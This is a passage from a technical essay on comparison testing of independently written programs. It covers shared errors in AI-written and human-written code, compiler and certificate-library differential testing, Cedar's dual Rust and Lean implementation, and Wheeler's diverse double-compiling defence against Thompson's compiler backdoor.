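Other researchers have asked how many wrong programs they would detect by looking for disagreements between versions, rather than how often versions fail together.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 models write ten programs for each of several hundred short Python tasks. They ran each set of ten programs on 1,000 inputs and compared the outputs. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least half the rate at which two randomly chosen programs disagree.

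On average, disagreements among the ten programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, two sets of problems. In the remaining third or so of the tasks with errors, all ten programs gave the same wrong answers. The average error rate on tasks where the programs never disagreed was 19% for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. Programs that agreed were therefore less likely to be wrong, but a project that accepted all of them would still have accepted many incorrect ones.

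These are results for several programs by one model, so they should represent a difficult case for comparison. Valentin and colleagues also varied the set-up for one model, GPT-4o:

| Change | Errors detected, MBPP | Errors detected, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 programs | 40% | 33% |
| 10 programs | 72% | 70% |
| 50 programs | 81% | 82% |
| 100 inputs, 10 programs | 68% | 66% |
| 10,000 inputs, 10 programs | 74% | 72% |

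Testing with a hundred times as many inputs improved detection less than adding a few more programs. This is consistent with most undetected errors being shared misunderstandings, which no input can reveal. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Some of that increase may come from additional scattered mistakes, which are easy to detect but make the programs worse.

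The paper reports no false alarms, which follows from its assumption that every input has exactly one right answer. The angle problem in the missile program shows that this assumption is not always true.

Agreement is a better sign of correctness when the programs come from different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared programs by four models from different companies (Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) on an extended version of HumanEval. When all four programs gave the same outputs, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time. When the outputs differed, the pass rate was 52.9%. About one in 20 unanimous results was therefore wrong, even on short tasks that models have been trained on for years.

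Liu calls the rate of unanimous wrong answers the shared-error floor and models it as a product:

floor = P(all *M* models are wrong) × *s*^*M*

Here *s* is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on the same 10% of questions and *s* is 0.7, the floor is 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or about 2.4%. With only two possible outputs, *s* is 1 and the floor is 10%.

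Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems but only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions. Liu examined the science questions that all four models got wrong and found that the models had often applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. A specification that departs from common practice could lead AI programmers to make the same kind of mistake.

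Liu also measured how strongly errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the reduction in correlation thus came from using a second model, and choosing one from a different family added only a little.

Choosing the most popular program from a large pool has the same problem. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups programs by their behaviour. For one small model, the largest group was mostly wrong in 23 of 349 cases, even though each pool contained at least two correct programs. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) describe a "popularity trap", in which picking the most typical solution favours common mistakes. They judged similarity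 from the code's text and the models' confidence rather than outputs, so their result is only indirect evidence about comparison testing.

*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) criticises strict comparison for another reason. If correct programs differ on even one unusual input, a method that groups only identical programs may find no majority. The paper therefore chooses the program with the highest average agreement across all tests. This is sensible for picking a good program automatically, but in safety-relevant code somebody should examine the unusual input on which good programs differ.

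### Shared errors outside code

Results from multiple-choice questions suggest that these overlaps are not limited to programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

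Random choice is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably cluster on them too. The study did not compare the models with people. Mistakes in the answer keys could also inflate the overlap, because good models would agree on correct answers that were marked wrong.

Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors, but models from different companies can also share them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A project that wants two independent AI authors could check how often the candidate models give the same wrong answers before choosing a pair.

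More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with ability.

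This appears to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had more distinctive failures, but the two findings may be compatible. Few of Nogueira's twelve models were strong, so a strong model was usually paired with a weak one, and it avoided the simple mistakes that weak models share. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. Strong models could fail differently from weak ones and still fail like each other, and that resemblance would matter more to a project that uses only the best models available. Nobody has yet shown this pattern in programs written by current coding agents.

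A legal benchmark shows that comparing models' answers can catch errors that a majority vote misses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model, at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%, while the vote was wrong on 15.7%. Requiring unanimity would have flagged almost every error, but someone would have had to settle every question on which the models disagreed.

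## Human-written and AI-written programs paired with each other

AI-written versions often share faults, even when different models write them. A human-written version could compensate for these faults if human programmers tend to get different inputs wrong. Measuring this requires many programs of both kinds for the same specification. Programming contests can supply the human-written programs, because thousands of people have submitted solutions to the same short problems, many of them before language models could write code.

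### How much a second human program helps

Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, used submissions to the Online Judge, a contest website at the University of Valladolid that marks solutions automatically. They analysed 89,402 programs written to 60 specifications and measured the benefit of a second program with a ratio:

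improvement = average PFD of single programs / average PFD of pairs

A pair is a 1-out-of-2 system, so it fails only when both programs fail. If single programs fail on one input in 1,000 and pairs fail on one in 100,000, the improvement is a factor of 100. This means that when one program fails, the other also fails one time in 100. If failures were independent, the other would fail only one time in 1,000, and the improvement would be a factor of 1,000.

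To see how the benefit depends on quality, van der Meulen and Revilla removed the worst programs from each collection, a few at a time, and recalculated the ratio. Poor programs failed almost independently. As the collections improved, the ratio rose and then levelled off at around 100. It averaged 68 for PFDs between 0.001 and 0.01, and 135 for PFDs between 0.0001 and 0.001. Independent failures would give a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 in the second range.

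The ratio also varied widely between problems. One problem was to find the last non-zero digit of a factorial (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a given number). The most reliable of the faulty programs for this problem all failed on the input 9,375, and in that group adding a second program did not help at all.

The problem they studied most closely, called 3n+1, starts from a whole number. The program halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1 and counts the numbers along the way. Starting from 22, for example, the count is 16. Given two numbers, the program must report the longest count for any starting number between them.

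The problem statement does not mention that the first of the two numbers may be larger than the second. Many authors wrote a loop that counts up from the first number to the second, so it never runs if the first is larger. About a third of the first submissions that van der Meulen and Revilla classified had this fault. A program can avoid it by swapping the two numbers when the first is larger.

Authors who forgot the swap produced several different wrong answers. The fault list in van der Meulen (2008), *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, includes 3,114 programs that printed 0, 541 that printed 1, 145 that printed −1 and 231 that checked only the smallest number. Two authors picked at random from these four groups would match about 62% of the time. Comparing their outputs would expose the fault in the other 38% of pairs, but the improvement ratio counts those pairs as failing together.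 The ratio therefore understates what a comparison can catch, at least for this fault.

### Pairing humans with AI

In July 2026, Almeida and colleagues used the same website's archive to compare human and AI authors. They chose three problems: 3n+1, Factors and Factorials (list the prime factors of a factorial), and Factovisors (decide whether one number divides the factorial of another). The human programs date from before programmers routinely used language models. The researchers kept each author's first valid program in each language and discarded programs that failed every test. This left 15,295 human programs for 3n+1, 2,840 for Factors and Factorials, and 935 for Factovisors.

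Fourteen models wrote the AI programs. Five were commercial models from Google and OpenAI, and nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received the original problem statement and wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal, at five different temperatures if its temperature could be changed. The models made 24,800 attempts at each problem. The researchers ran all the programs on 5,000 inputs for 3n+1, 5,000 for Factovisors and 99 for Factors and Factorials.

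They then formed pairs in four ways: two human programs, two AI programs, two programs drawn at random from a mixed collection, and one human program with one AI program. The last method, which they call enforced pairing, corresponds to the Littlewood-Miller model. Like van der Meulen and Revilla, they compared collections with the same average PFD.

| Pair | Improvement on 3n+1, PFD 0.0001 | Improvement on Factovisors, PFD 0.00001 |
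|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Enforced pairing did best on both problems. Drawing both programs from the mixed collection gave an improvement of only 561 on 3n+1, because some of these pairs contained two human-written programs, which often failed together.

Some of this advantage was guaranteed, since a mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two same-kind pairs. At these PFDs, the improvement had to be at least 320 on 3n+1 and 153 on Factovisors. The actual improvements were much higher, so the human and AI programs seem to have failed on different inputs more often than the guarantee requires.

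Even so, the Factovisors pairs failed together about 250 times as often as independence predicts. On 3n+1, some collections did better than independence, with the AI program less likely than usual to fail when the human program failed. Almeida and colleagues call this a rare case and note that the programs are relatively simple.

### Inputs that only one side finds hard

Almeida and colleagues classed an input as hard if more than 20% of programs failed on it. Of the 5,000 inputs to 3n+1, 3,725 were hard for human authors, and about 43% of human programs failed on them. Programs written by commercial models failed on the same inputs about 2.5% of the time.

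The number 3,725 suggests why. If the test inputs were every pair with a first number from 1 to 100 and a second from 1 to 50, the first number would be larger in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 pairs. Those are the pairs that a program without the swap gets wrong.

The open-weight models had trouble with the same 3,725 inputs. On this problem, then, the commercial models differed from both the human programmers and the open-weight models. The commercial models may have followed the problem statement more carefully, or their training data may have covered the trap. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that similar specifications, programs and discussions have long been available online. A bank's new payment rule would have no such public discussion of its traps.

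On Factovisors, 3,926 inputs were moderately difficult for human authors, meaning that between 5% and 20% of their programs failed. Commercial models had low failure rates on 4,128 inputs, while 4,982 inputs were hard for open-weight models. The failures were more scattered than on 3n+1, so no single misreading seems to explain them.

The pattern was reversed on Factors and Factorials. Of the 99 inputs, 98 were hard for commercial models and all 99 were hard for open-weight models, while human programs mostly failed on fewer than 20%. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the AI programs did not print answers in the exact layout the tests required. Van der Meulen and Revilla had avoided this problem by comparing only the numbers and ignoring stray commas or text. Such layout faults count as a difference between human and AI authors, but a convergence test would easily reveal them because they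 would cause a mismatch on nearly every input.

The missing swap explains why the full collections differ, but it can't explain the improvement of 6,342. A program without the swap fails on 3,725 of 5,000 inputs, a PFD of 0.745, so the researchers had to remove practically every such program to bring the average PFD down to 0.0001. The remaining programs had rarer faults. In the 2008 study, for example, the most reliable faulty programs often mishandled the number 1. These rarer faults matter more to a project, because a convergence test between a human version without the swap and an AI version with it would expose the omission almost immediately.

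### When the ratio only counts programs

The most reliable collections contain so few faulty programs that the improvement ratio no longer measures diversity. Suppose a collection has 1,205 programs that never fail and one that sometimes does. Under the formula, a pair fails only if the faulty program fills both places. When the first program fails, the chance that the second is the same program is 1 in 1,206, so the improvement ratio is 1,206, whatever the fault is.

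Almeida and colleagues give exactly this figure for AI programs on Factors and Factorials at a PFD of 0.00001. Several of their other figures for very reliable collections also match the number of programs that never failed.

| Collection | Programs that never failed | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and Factorials, human | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, AI | 1,205 | 1,206 |
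| Factors and Factorials, human, C only | 896 | 897 |
| Factors and Factorials, AI, C only | 383 | 384 |
| 3n+1, AI | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
| 3n+1, AI, C++ only | 3,848 | 3,850 |

The first two rows show only that Almeida and colleagues had more flawless human programs, though they interpret the rows as evidence that human programs are more diverse at this level. They do warn that a single remaining fault can inflate results at the extremes, and these rows are an especially clear example.

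Almeida and colleagues' most striking result has a similar problem. When they paired human programs with programs from open-weight models on 3n+1, at a PFD of 0.00001, reliability improved by a factor of more than 2.9 million. They call this deceptive because, in their view, the open-weight programs failed often and haphazardly, so the pair's reliability came almost entirely from the human program. The general point is sound. If one program fails on half of all inputs and the other independently fails on one in 10,000, the pair is 10,000 times as reliable as the weak program but only twice as reliable as the strong one.

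Another possible explanation for the improvement of 2.9 million is the size of the collections. At least 7,954 human programs and 5,848 open-weight ones remained, which makes more than 46 million possible pairs, each tested on 5,000 inputs. An improvement that large corresponds to about one case in which a human and an AI program failed on the same input. A second case would have halved the improvement, and with no such cases it would have been infinite.

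The main results are less fragile, but the Factovisors figures still depend on few failures. At an average PFD of 0.00001, about 550 human programs tested on 5,000 inputs produce only about 28 wrong outputs. The improvements of 212 and 407 both depend on those outputs, so the factor of two between them is unreliable. The 3n+1 figures depend on more wrong outputs, about 4,000, although one bad program can produce hundreds of them.

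All these PFDs also depend on the test inputs. A program without the swap has a PFD of 0.745 in this study but 0.49 in the 2008 study, which used every pair of numbers from 1 to 50. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes the same effect in AI-written missile programs. A distribution that placed the radar points closer together raised the failure rate by up to 3.9 times, while changing the random seed altered it by only 10% to 20%. Van der Meulen and Revilla also point out that small test numbers never make the calculation overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the computer to store correctly. Contestants had to handle numbers up to a million, so some of the supposedly flawless programs may have had faults of this kind.

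### Temperature and language

Almeida and colleagues also tested whether raising the temperature made pairs more diverse. For two AI programs, the improvement rose with temperature, reaching 3.51 on 3n+1 and 4.73 on Factovisors at the highest setting. It stayed at about 1.15 on Factors and Factorials, where layout faults were very common. Higher temperatures also produced more unusable programs, with the number of valid Factovisors programs falling from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

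When a human-written program was paired with an AI-written one, temperature did not affect the improvement, which stayed at about 2.34 on 3n+1, 8.20 on Factors and Factorials, and 15.20 on Factovisors. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental difference between AI and human reasoning that changing the temperature does not remove.

A simpler explanation is that the ratio may compare the pair with the AI program alone, in which case it depends only on how often the human program fails when the AI program does. On 3n+1, the open-weight models mostly failed on inputs that need the swap, and about 43% of human programs failed on those inputs too. That would give a ratio of 1/0.43, or 2.33, almost exactly the reported figure. The human programs were the same at every temperature, so the ratio would stay constant as long as the AI programs failed on the same kinds of input, however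 often they failed.

These small ratios are probably a better guide for a project than the ones in the thousands, because the researchers calculated them without first removing the less reliable programs, and a project without an oracle cannot select programs by their PFD. On this measure, adding a human-written program helped more than adding a second AI program on two of the three problems. On 3n+1 it helped less than a second AI program at the highest temperature, because so many human authors forgot the swap. The figures come only from models with a temperature setting, many of them weak, so a pair that includes a current coding agent could give quite different results.

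The evidence on programming languages is mixed. Van der Meulen and Revilla found that pairing a C program with a Pascal program improved reliability by only about 13% more than splitting the same programs into random groups. For C and C++, the gain was 2%. They did find one clear difference between languages on 3n+1. C and C++ programmers often left out the last number, while programmers who used Pascal's counting loop, which names its first and last values directly, rarely made mistakes with it.

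Almeida and colleagues report much larger effects for AI authors on 3n+1. At a PFD of 0.00005, pairing an AI-written C++ program with an AI-written Java program gave an improvement of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for AI pairs in any language and 193 for human C++ and Java pairs. But on Factovisors, at a PFD of 0.0001, the improvement was 817 for human C++ and Java pairs and 349 for AI ones.

The figure of 44,378 is more than twice what independence would give, but it corresponds to only about 80 joint failures across all pairs and inputs. One fault shared by two programs could produce that many. Ron and colleagues found the same mistake about circles in three programming languages, so changing the language can't be relied on to remove a misunderstanding. Changing the language also has a drawback, since 66% of the AI-written Pascal programs for 3n+1 failed every test or did not compile.

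### Finding a human author

Programmers who work without language models are becoming harder to find. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers there increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing their own. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

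An AI company is an extreme case. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions US programmers contributed to the code-sharing site GitHub, with lower shares elsewhere. Even at 29%, a module of ten functions would probably contain some AI-written code unless the project took steps to prevent it.

A human author who accepts a model's code may also accept its mistakes. In *Lost at C* (2022), a study of 58 users writing code in C, the model's suggestions probably made programs more correct and did not increase the rate of severe security bugs. But when a suggestion contained a bug, users sometimes changed details such as variable names and left the bug in place. Code edited this way would look different from the model's but fail on the same inputs. The study used an early model, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how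 often it happens now.

More recently, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions in which introductory programming students solved tasks with an AI assistant. Students more often clarified the task when the assistant made a mistake of its own, and more often inspected and repaired the code themselves when the researchers had inserted a small bug into code that otherwise ran. If professionals behave similarly, a programmer who notices that a model has misread a requirement may explain it again and let the same model rewrite the code. This can correct the misreadings the programmer notices, but the rest of the program is still the model's work.

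These studies show how a model's mistakes could enter a human version, but not how often an AI-assisted human version fails on the same inputs as an AI-written one. Almeida and colleagues leave pairs involving AI-assisted programmers to future work. A direct test would have programmers write to the same specification with and without a model's help, then compare both sets of programs with versions the model wrote alone.

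Even a little copying could remove most of the benefit. Suppose one in 100 supposedly human versions was written by the same model as the AI version and has exactly the same faults. On 3n+1, with a PFD of 0.0001, such a pair fails together on one input in 10,000. Averaged over all pairs, these copies add one joint failure per million inputs, more than 60 times as many as the genuine human-AI pairs. The improvement falls from 6,342 to about 98.

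An alternative to supervising a programmer is to use a version that people wrote before AI assistance became common. A bank replacing an old payment module could include the old code in the comparison, as long as none of the AI authors had seen it. Requirements may have changed since the old code was written, so some mismatches would come from outdated rules rather than faults. The programmers who wrote the old module may also have misread the specification, but they could not have copied the misreading from a language model.

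## Comparison testing in working software: compilers, access control and build tools

Developers also compare independent programs to find faults in software that people already rely on. They mostly publish counts of the faults they found. These counts are good evidence that comparison finds real faults, but readers can learn little from them about what it misses, because without an oracle, developers learn of a missed fault only if something else exposes it.

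### Compilers

Compilers suit comparison testing because many teams have independently written compilers for the same language. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) extended McKeeman's comparisons of C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program prints a checksum of the final values of its global variables, which testers can compare across compilers. A compiler bug that changes any of those values will almost certainly change the checksum.

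The hard part is writing test programs that have only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything. One is adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer can hold. GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated *x* + 1 > *x* as always true, yet calculated the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer. This is inconsistent but not a bug, because the standard doesn't define the sum. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may make different choices, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. Test programs that depended on any of this would produce many false alarms.

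Csmith therefore builds each program piece by piece. It tracks which variables each piece may read or change and where each pointer may point, and discards any piece that could break a rule. Where it can't rule out a violation in advance, it adds a check that runs with the program. For example, it replaces ordinary addition with a function that tests for overflow first.

A convergence test should copy this precaution only in part. Yang and colleagues had no use for disagreements over anything the C standard left open, because the standard was fixed. A bank can still change its specification, so inputs that the specification does not cover are among the most useful to test.

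Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers, accounted for 281 of the bugs, and GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. But 186 of the 281 made the compiler crash, which a tester can see without a second compiler. Comparison deserves credit for the other 95, which were wrong-code bugs, meaning that the compiler produced a program that behaved incorrectly.

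The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, even though Csmith's programs executed little code that the suites had not. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's suite raised the share of lines executed only from 75.1% to 75.6%. A line can work for most values and fail for a few, so line coverage is a poor guide to whether a comparison has used enough inputs.

### Why compilers seldom share a wrong answer

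Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, wrote in the blog post *Independence in N-Version Programming* that he had half expected compilers to share errors, because many compiler writers learn from the same textbooks and papers. A slightly wrong description of an algorithm could have ended up in all their compilers. But his group never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program.

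Regehr's explanation is that most of the bugs were deep inside the optimiser, the part of a compiler that makes a program faster without changing what it does. Of the 79 GCC bugs, 49 were in this middle stage and none were in the front end, which reads the C code. GCC and LLVM each translate C into their own internal form before optimising it, so their developers solve different problems and have few opportunities to make the same mistake. He guesses that in experiments like Knight and Leveson's, more of the difficulty lay in the specification, which every author had to interpret.

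This is plausible, but the tests were unlikely to reveal shared misreadings. Csmith avoids the unclear parts of the standard, and Yang and colleagues describe it as rather poor at finding departures from the standard. Regehr says compilers may well share errors in rarely used features that his group did not test, such as rounding modes. In earlier work, the group found that every compiler it tested sometimes mishandled "volatile" variables, whose values can change outside the program's control, but it did not check whether the compilers made the same mistakes.

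Replying to a reader, Regehr accepted that comparison would miss an error common to all compilers, but added that if every compiler does the same thing, it is probably right and the standard should change. In his example, most compilers treated a certain division as undefined although he thought the standard defined it, and the next edition of the standard made it undefined. That approach is reasonable for a programming language, where users mostly need consistency, but a hospital can't make a dose safe by changing its specification to match the code.

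The absence of shared errors also does not show that compilers fail independently. If none of 95 wrong-code bugs produced a matching error in another compiler, the true share of bugs that do is probably below about 3%, so nearly every wrong-code bug will cause a mismatch that comparison testing can detect. But GCC 4.5.0 mistranslated only about 54 random programs in a million. If it also failed on 1% of the programs that another compiler mistranslated, the two would fail together about 185 times as often as independence predicts, and a sample of 95 bugs could easily contain no shared errors.

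If Regehr is right about where the difficulty lies, agreement between versions is better evidence of correctness for a compiler than for a payment check, where most of the difficulty is in reading the rules. This would also apply when an AI-written compiler is checked against a human-written one.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. They found wrong-code bugs in the unproved parts, but after about six years of processor time they had found none of the optimiser bugs they found in every other compiler. This suggests that proof and comparison work well together, and Amazon later combined them in an access-control system.

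### Access control: a fast version and a simple one

Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. When a user tries to open a file, for example, the application sends the request to Cedar's authorization engine, which returns "allow" or "deny". The engine allows the request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how the authors' team at Amazon Web Services wrote the engine's logic twice.

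The production version is in Rust, a language suited to fast programs. The other is a model in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. The model is much shorter because it does not have to be fast or give helpful error messages. The code that evaluates rules and makes decisions takes 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust. The validator, which checks in advance that a set of rules makes sense, takes 532 lines in Lean and 6,702 in Rust.

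The team proved, among other things, that the model denies a request whenever a "forbid" rule applies, and that rules approved by the validator never cause a type error, such as asking whether one user is less than another. These proofs cover every possible input to the model, but they do not apply to the Rust code that customers use. To check that the Rust code behaves like the model, the team runs both on millions of random inputs every day and investigates any difference.

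Cedar's main generator first creates a description of an application's data, then data that fits the description, and then rules and requests about that data. If it created rules, users and files separately, most rules would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. Even with this approach, more than a third of the conditions in its rules were simply "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced that share to about a tenth.

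| How the team found the faults | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the Rust version with the Lean model | 10 | The two versions measured the length of a text differently |
| Testing the Rust version for properties it should have | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |
| Proving facts about the model | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |

According to the developers' descriptions, three of the ten faults found by comparison were errors in the Rust version or a package it used, and one was an error in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. In two cases the versions merely used different names for the same function. In the other four, the developers recorded a difference without saying which version was right. In one of these, the versions measured the length of a text in different units, such as bytes or characters. As with the bank's midnight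 rule, nobody had settled which was correct, and the team removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that their tests missed. Three appeared only on inputs that the generators rarely or never produced, three appeared only on malformed inputs, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. The team found one of the nine, the validator that never finished, only while trying to prove that it always finishes. None of the recorded causes is a mistake shared by both versions, but such a mistake would also be the hardest to find.

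Cedar is a strong argument for building the second version differently and keeping it simple. A person can read a few hundred lines and judge whether they express the intended rules, which is much harder with several thousand lines of optimised code. A short version with proofs is also closer to the possibly perfect second version that Littlewood and Rushby had in mind. But the Lean model was not written blind, and it serves as Cedar's specification, so if the team misunderstood what customers needed, both versions would contain the misunderstanding. Amazon apparently still considers the comparison worth running, since *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) cites several changes the Cedar team made to its tests in 2026.

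### Website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. The browser must trace the certificate through a chain of issuers to one it already trusts, and check what each issuer had permission to certify. If it accepts a bad certificate, an attacker can impersonate the bank. Several rival projects have written libraries for this task, all following the same standard, X.509.

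In 2014, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues compared eight of these libraries in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. They collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet, split them into parts and recombined the parts at random into 8,127,600 new ones, which they called frankencerts. By comparison, six of the libraries came with between 9 and 64 test certificates each. The frankencerts produced 208 patterns of disagreement, which the researchers traced to 15 causes by reading the source code.

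Many of these causes were security holes. Version 1 certificates, an old type, have no field showing whether their owners may issue certificates to others, so a library should normally reject any certificate issued with one. MatrixSSL and GnuTLS accepted such certificates. Anyone with a valid version 1 certificate from a trusted issuer could have created a fake certificate for any website, and programs using these libraries could have accepted it. The GnuTLS flaw came from a mix-up between two settings with similar names. Testing with the real certificates in the collection would not have revealed it.

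Unlike the compilers, the libraries often gave the same wrong answer. For each of four certificate flaws, the table shows how many of the eight libraries accepted a certificate with that flaw, and how many of the 28 pairs would have agreed on the wrong answer.

| Flaw in the certificate | Libraries that accepted it | Pairs that were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is not valid until a later date | 1 | 0 of 28 |
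| An untrusted version 1 certificate vouches for it | 2 | 1 of 28 |
| Its issuer may not certify this website | 3 | 3 of 28 |
| Its purpose is not to identify servers | 4 | 6 of 28 |

A project that compared only two libraries, chosen at random, would therefore have missed the last flaw about a fifth of the time. With three libraries, the figure falls to 4 in 56, or 7%.

Most of the shared errors were missing checks. Libraries that omit the same check accept the same invalid certificates, whereas optimisers can go wrong in many different ways. Some of the omissions were deliberate. MatrixSSL's developers left several checks to the application. GnuTLS used to check what a certificate was for, but its developers removed the check after users complained that it rejected certificates with incorrect entries while several other libraries accepted them. Pressure to be compatible made the libraries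 more alike, even though they had separate authors. These results support Regehr's explanation, since certificate checking consists largely of interpreting written rules. They also suggest that a permission check or payment limit will have more shared faults than a compiler.

The majority was sometimes wrong. The standard allows an issuer to forbid a second issuer from creating further issuers below it in the chain. The certificate at the end of the chain is exempt, even if its owner could also act as an issuer. Six of the eight libraries wrongly rejected such chains. MatrixSSL accepted them only because it ignored the restriction, so only GnuTLS implemented the rule correctly.

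Brubaker and colleagues also found a serious problem with warnings, which they would have missed if they had compared only the browsers' decisions and not their reasons for rejecting certificates. Every browser rejected a certificate that was both expired and from an untrusted issuer, but Safari and the Linux version of Chrome told the user only that it had expired. People often ignore that warning because it usually means that an administrator has been careless.

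Later researchers have mostly tried to choose certificates more cleverly, and *ParsEval* (2024) lists several of these attempts. In *Chai* (2026), Villa, Kim and colleagues had AI agents propose changes to certificates and study how 13 libraries responded before proposing the next ones. With 1,500 certificates they found 147 distinct disagreements, while the best earlier tool found 73 with about 500,000. The older tool still found 43 that the agents missed.

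One disagreement exposed a critical fault in wolfSSL, a library used in billions of devices. While checking a certificate chain, wolfSSL temporarily added the other side's certificates to its list of trusted issuers. It was supposed to remove any certificate that did not lead to a trusted issuer, but it searched for the certificate by an optional label. A certificate without the label stayed on the list, and wolfSSL accepted a chain that two other libraries rejected. The developers fixed the fault in the next release. Comparison seems to have worked better here than reading the code. When Villa and colleagues asked coding agents to search wolfSSL's source for flaws of this type, Claude Code found the fault in one of 30 attempts, and Codex found it in none of 30.

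*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) reports a similar success with digital signatures, where one library accepted a malformed block of data that all the others rejected.

AI-chosen inputs can cover too narrow a range of cases for convergence testing. Villa and colleagues found that parallel searches guided by the same model kept returning to the same few well-known attacks, so they had to assign each search its own area. A project that uses AI-generated inputs should therefore add others from a random generator or a person.

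### A compiler that hides its own fault

Csmith looks for accidental mistakes in compilers, but an attacker can also put a fault there on purpose. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler attack that no amount of reading source code would reveal. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs, and it is itself a program with source code and a binary. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains how the attack works:

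1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler translates the operating system's login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. The attacker makes a further change so that, whenever the compiler translates its own source, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary and restores the original source.

The source is now clean, but the binary still contains both changes. Even someone who suspects the binary has to use it to rebuild the compiler from the clean source, and it puts both changes into the new binary. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never noticed.

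Wheeler's defence uses a second compiler with a different origin. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998, inspired by an exercise of McKeeman's for finding compiler defects. Wheeler worked it out in detail, and it is also the subject of his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Let *A* be the suspect binary, *s* the source that supposedly produced it, and *T* the second compiler. The check has four steps:

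1. Compile *s* with *A* and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. Thompson's compiler would pass this step too, so it shows only that the process is repeatable.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*.
3. Compile *s* with *B* to get another compiler, *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B*'s machine code will differ from *A*'s because *T* chooses different instructions. But if *A* contains no hidden code, both are translations of the same source and should behave identically. *A* turned *s* into an exact copy of *A* in step 1, so *B* must do the same, and *C* will match *A*. If *A* does contain hidden code, *C* will lack it because the steps that produced *C* never ran *A*, so the two files will differ.

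Wheeler's argument depends on four conditions:

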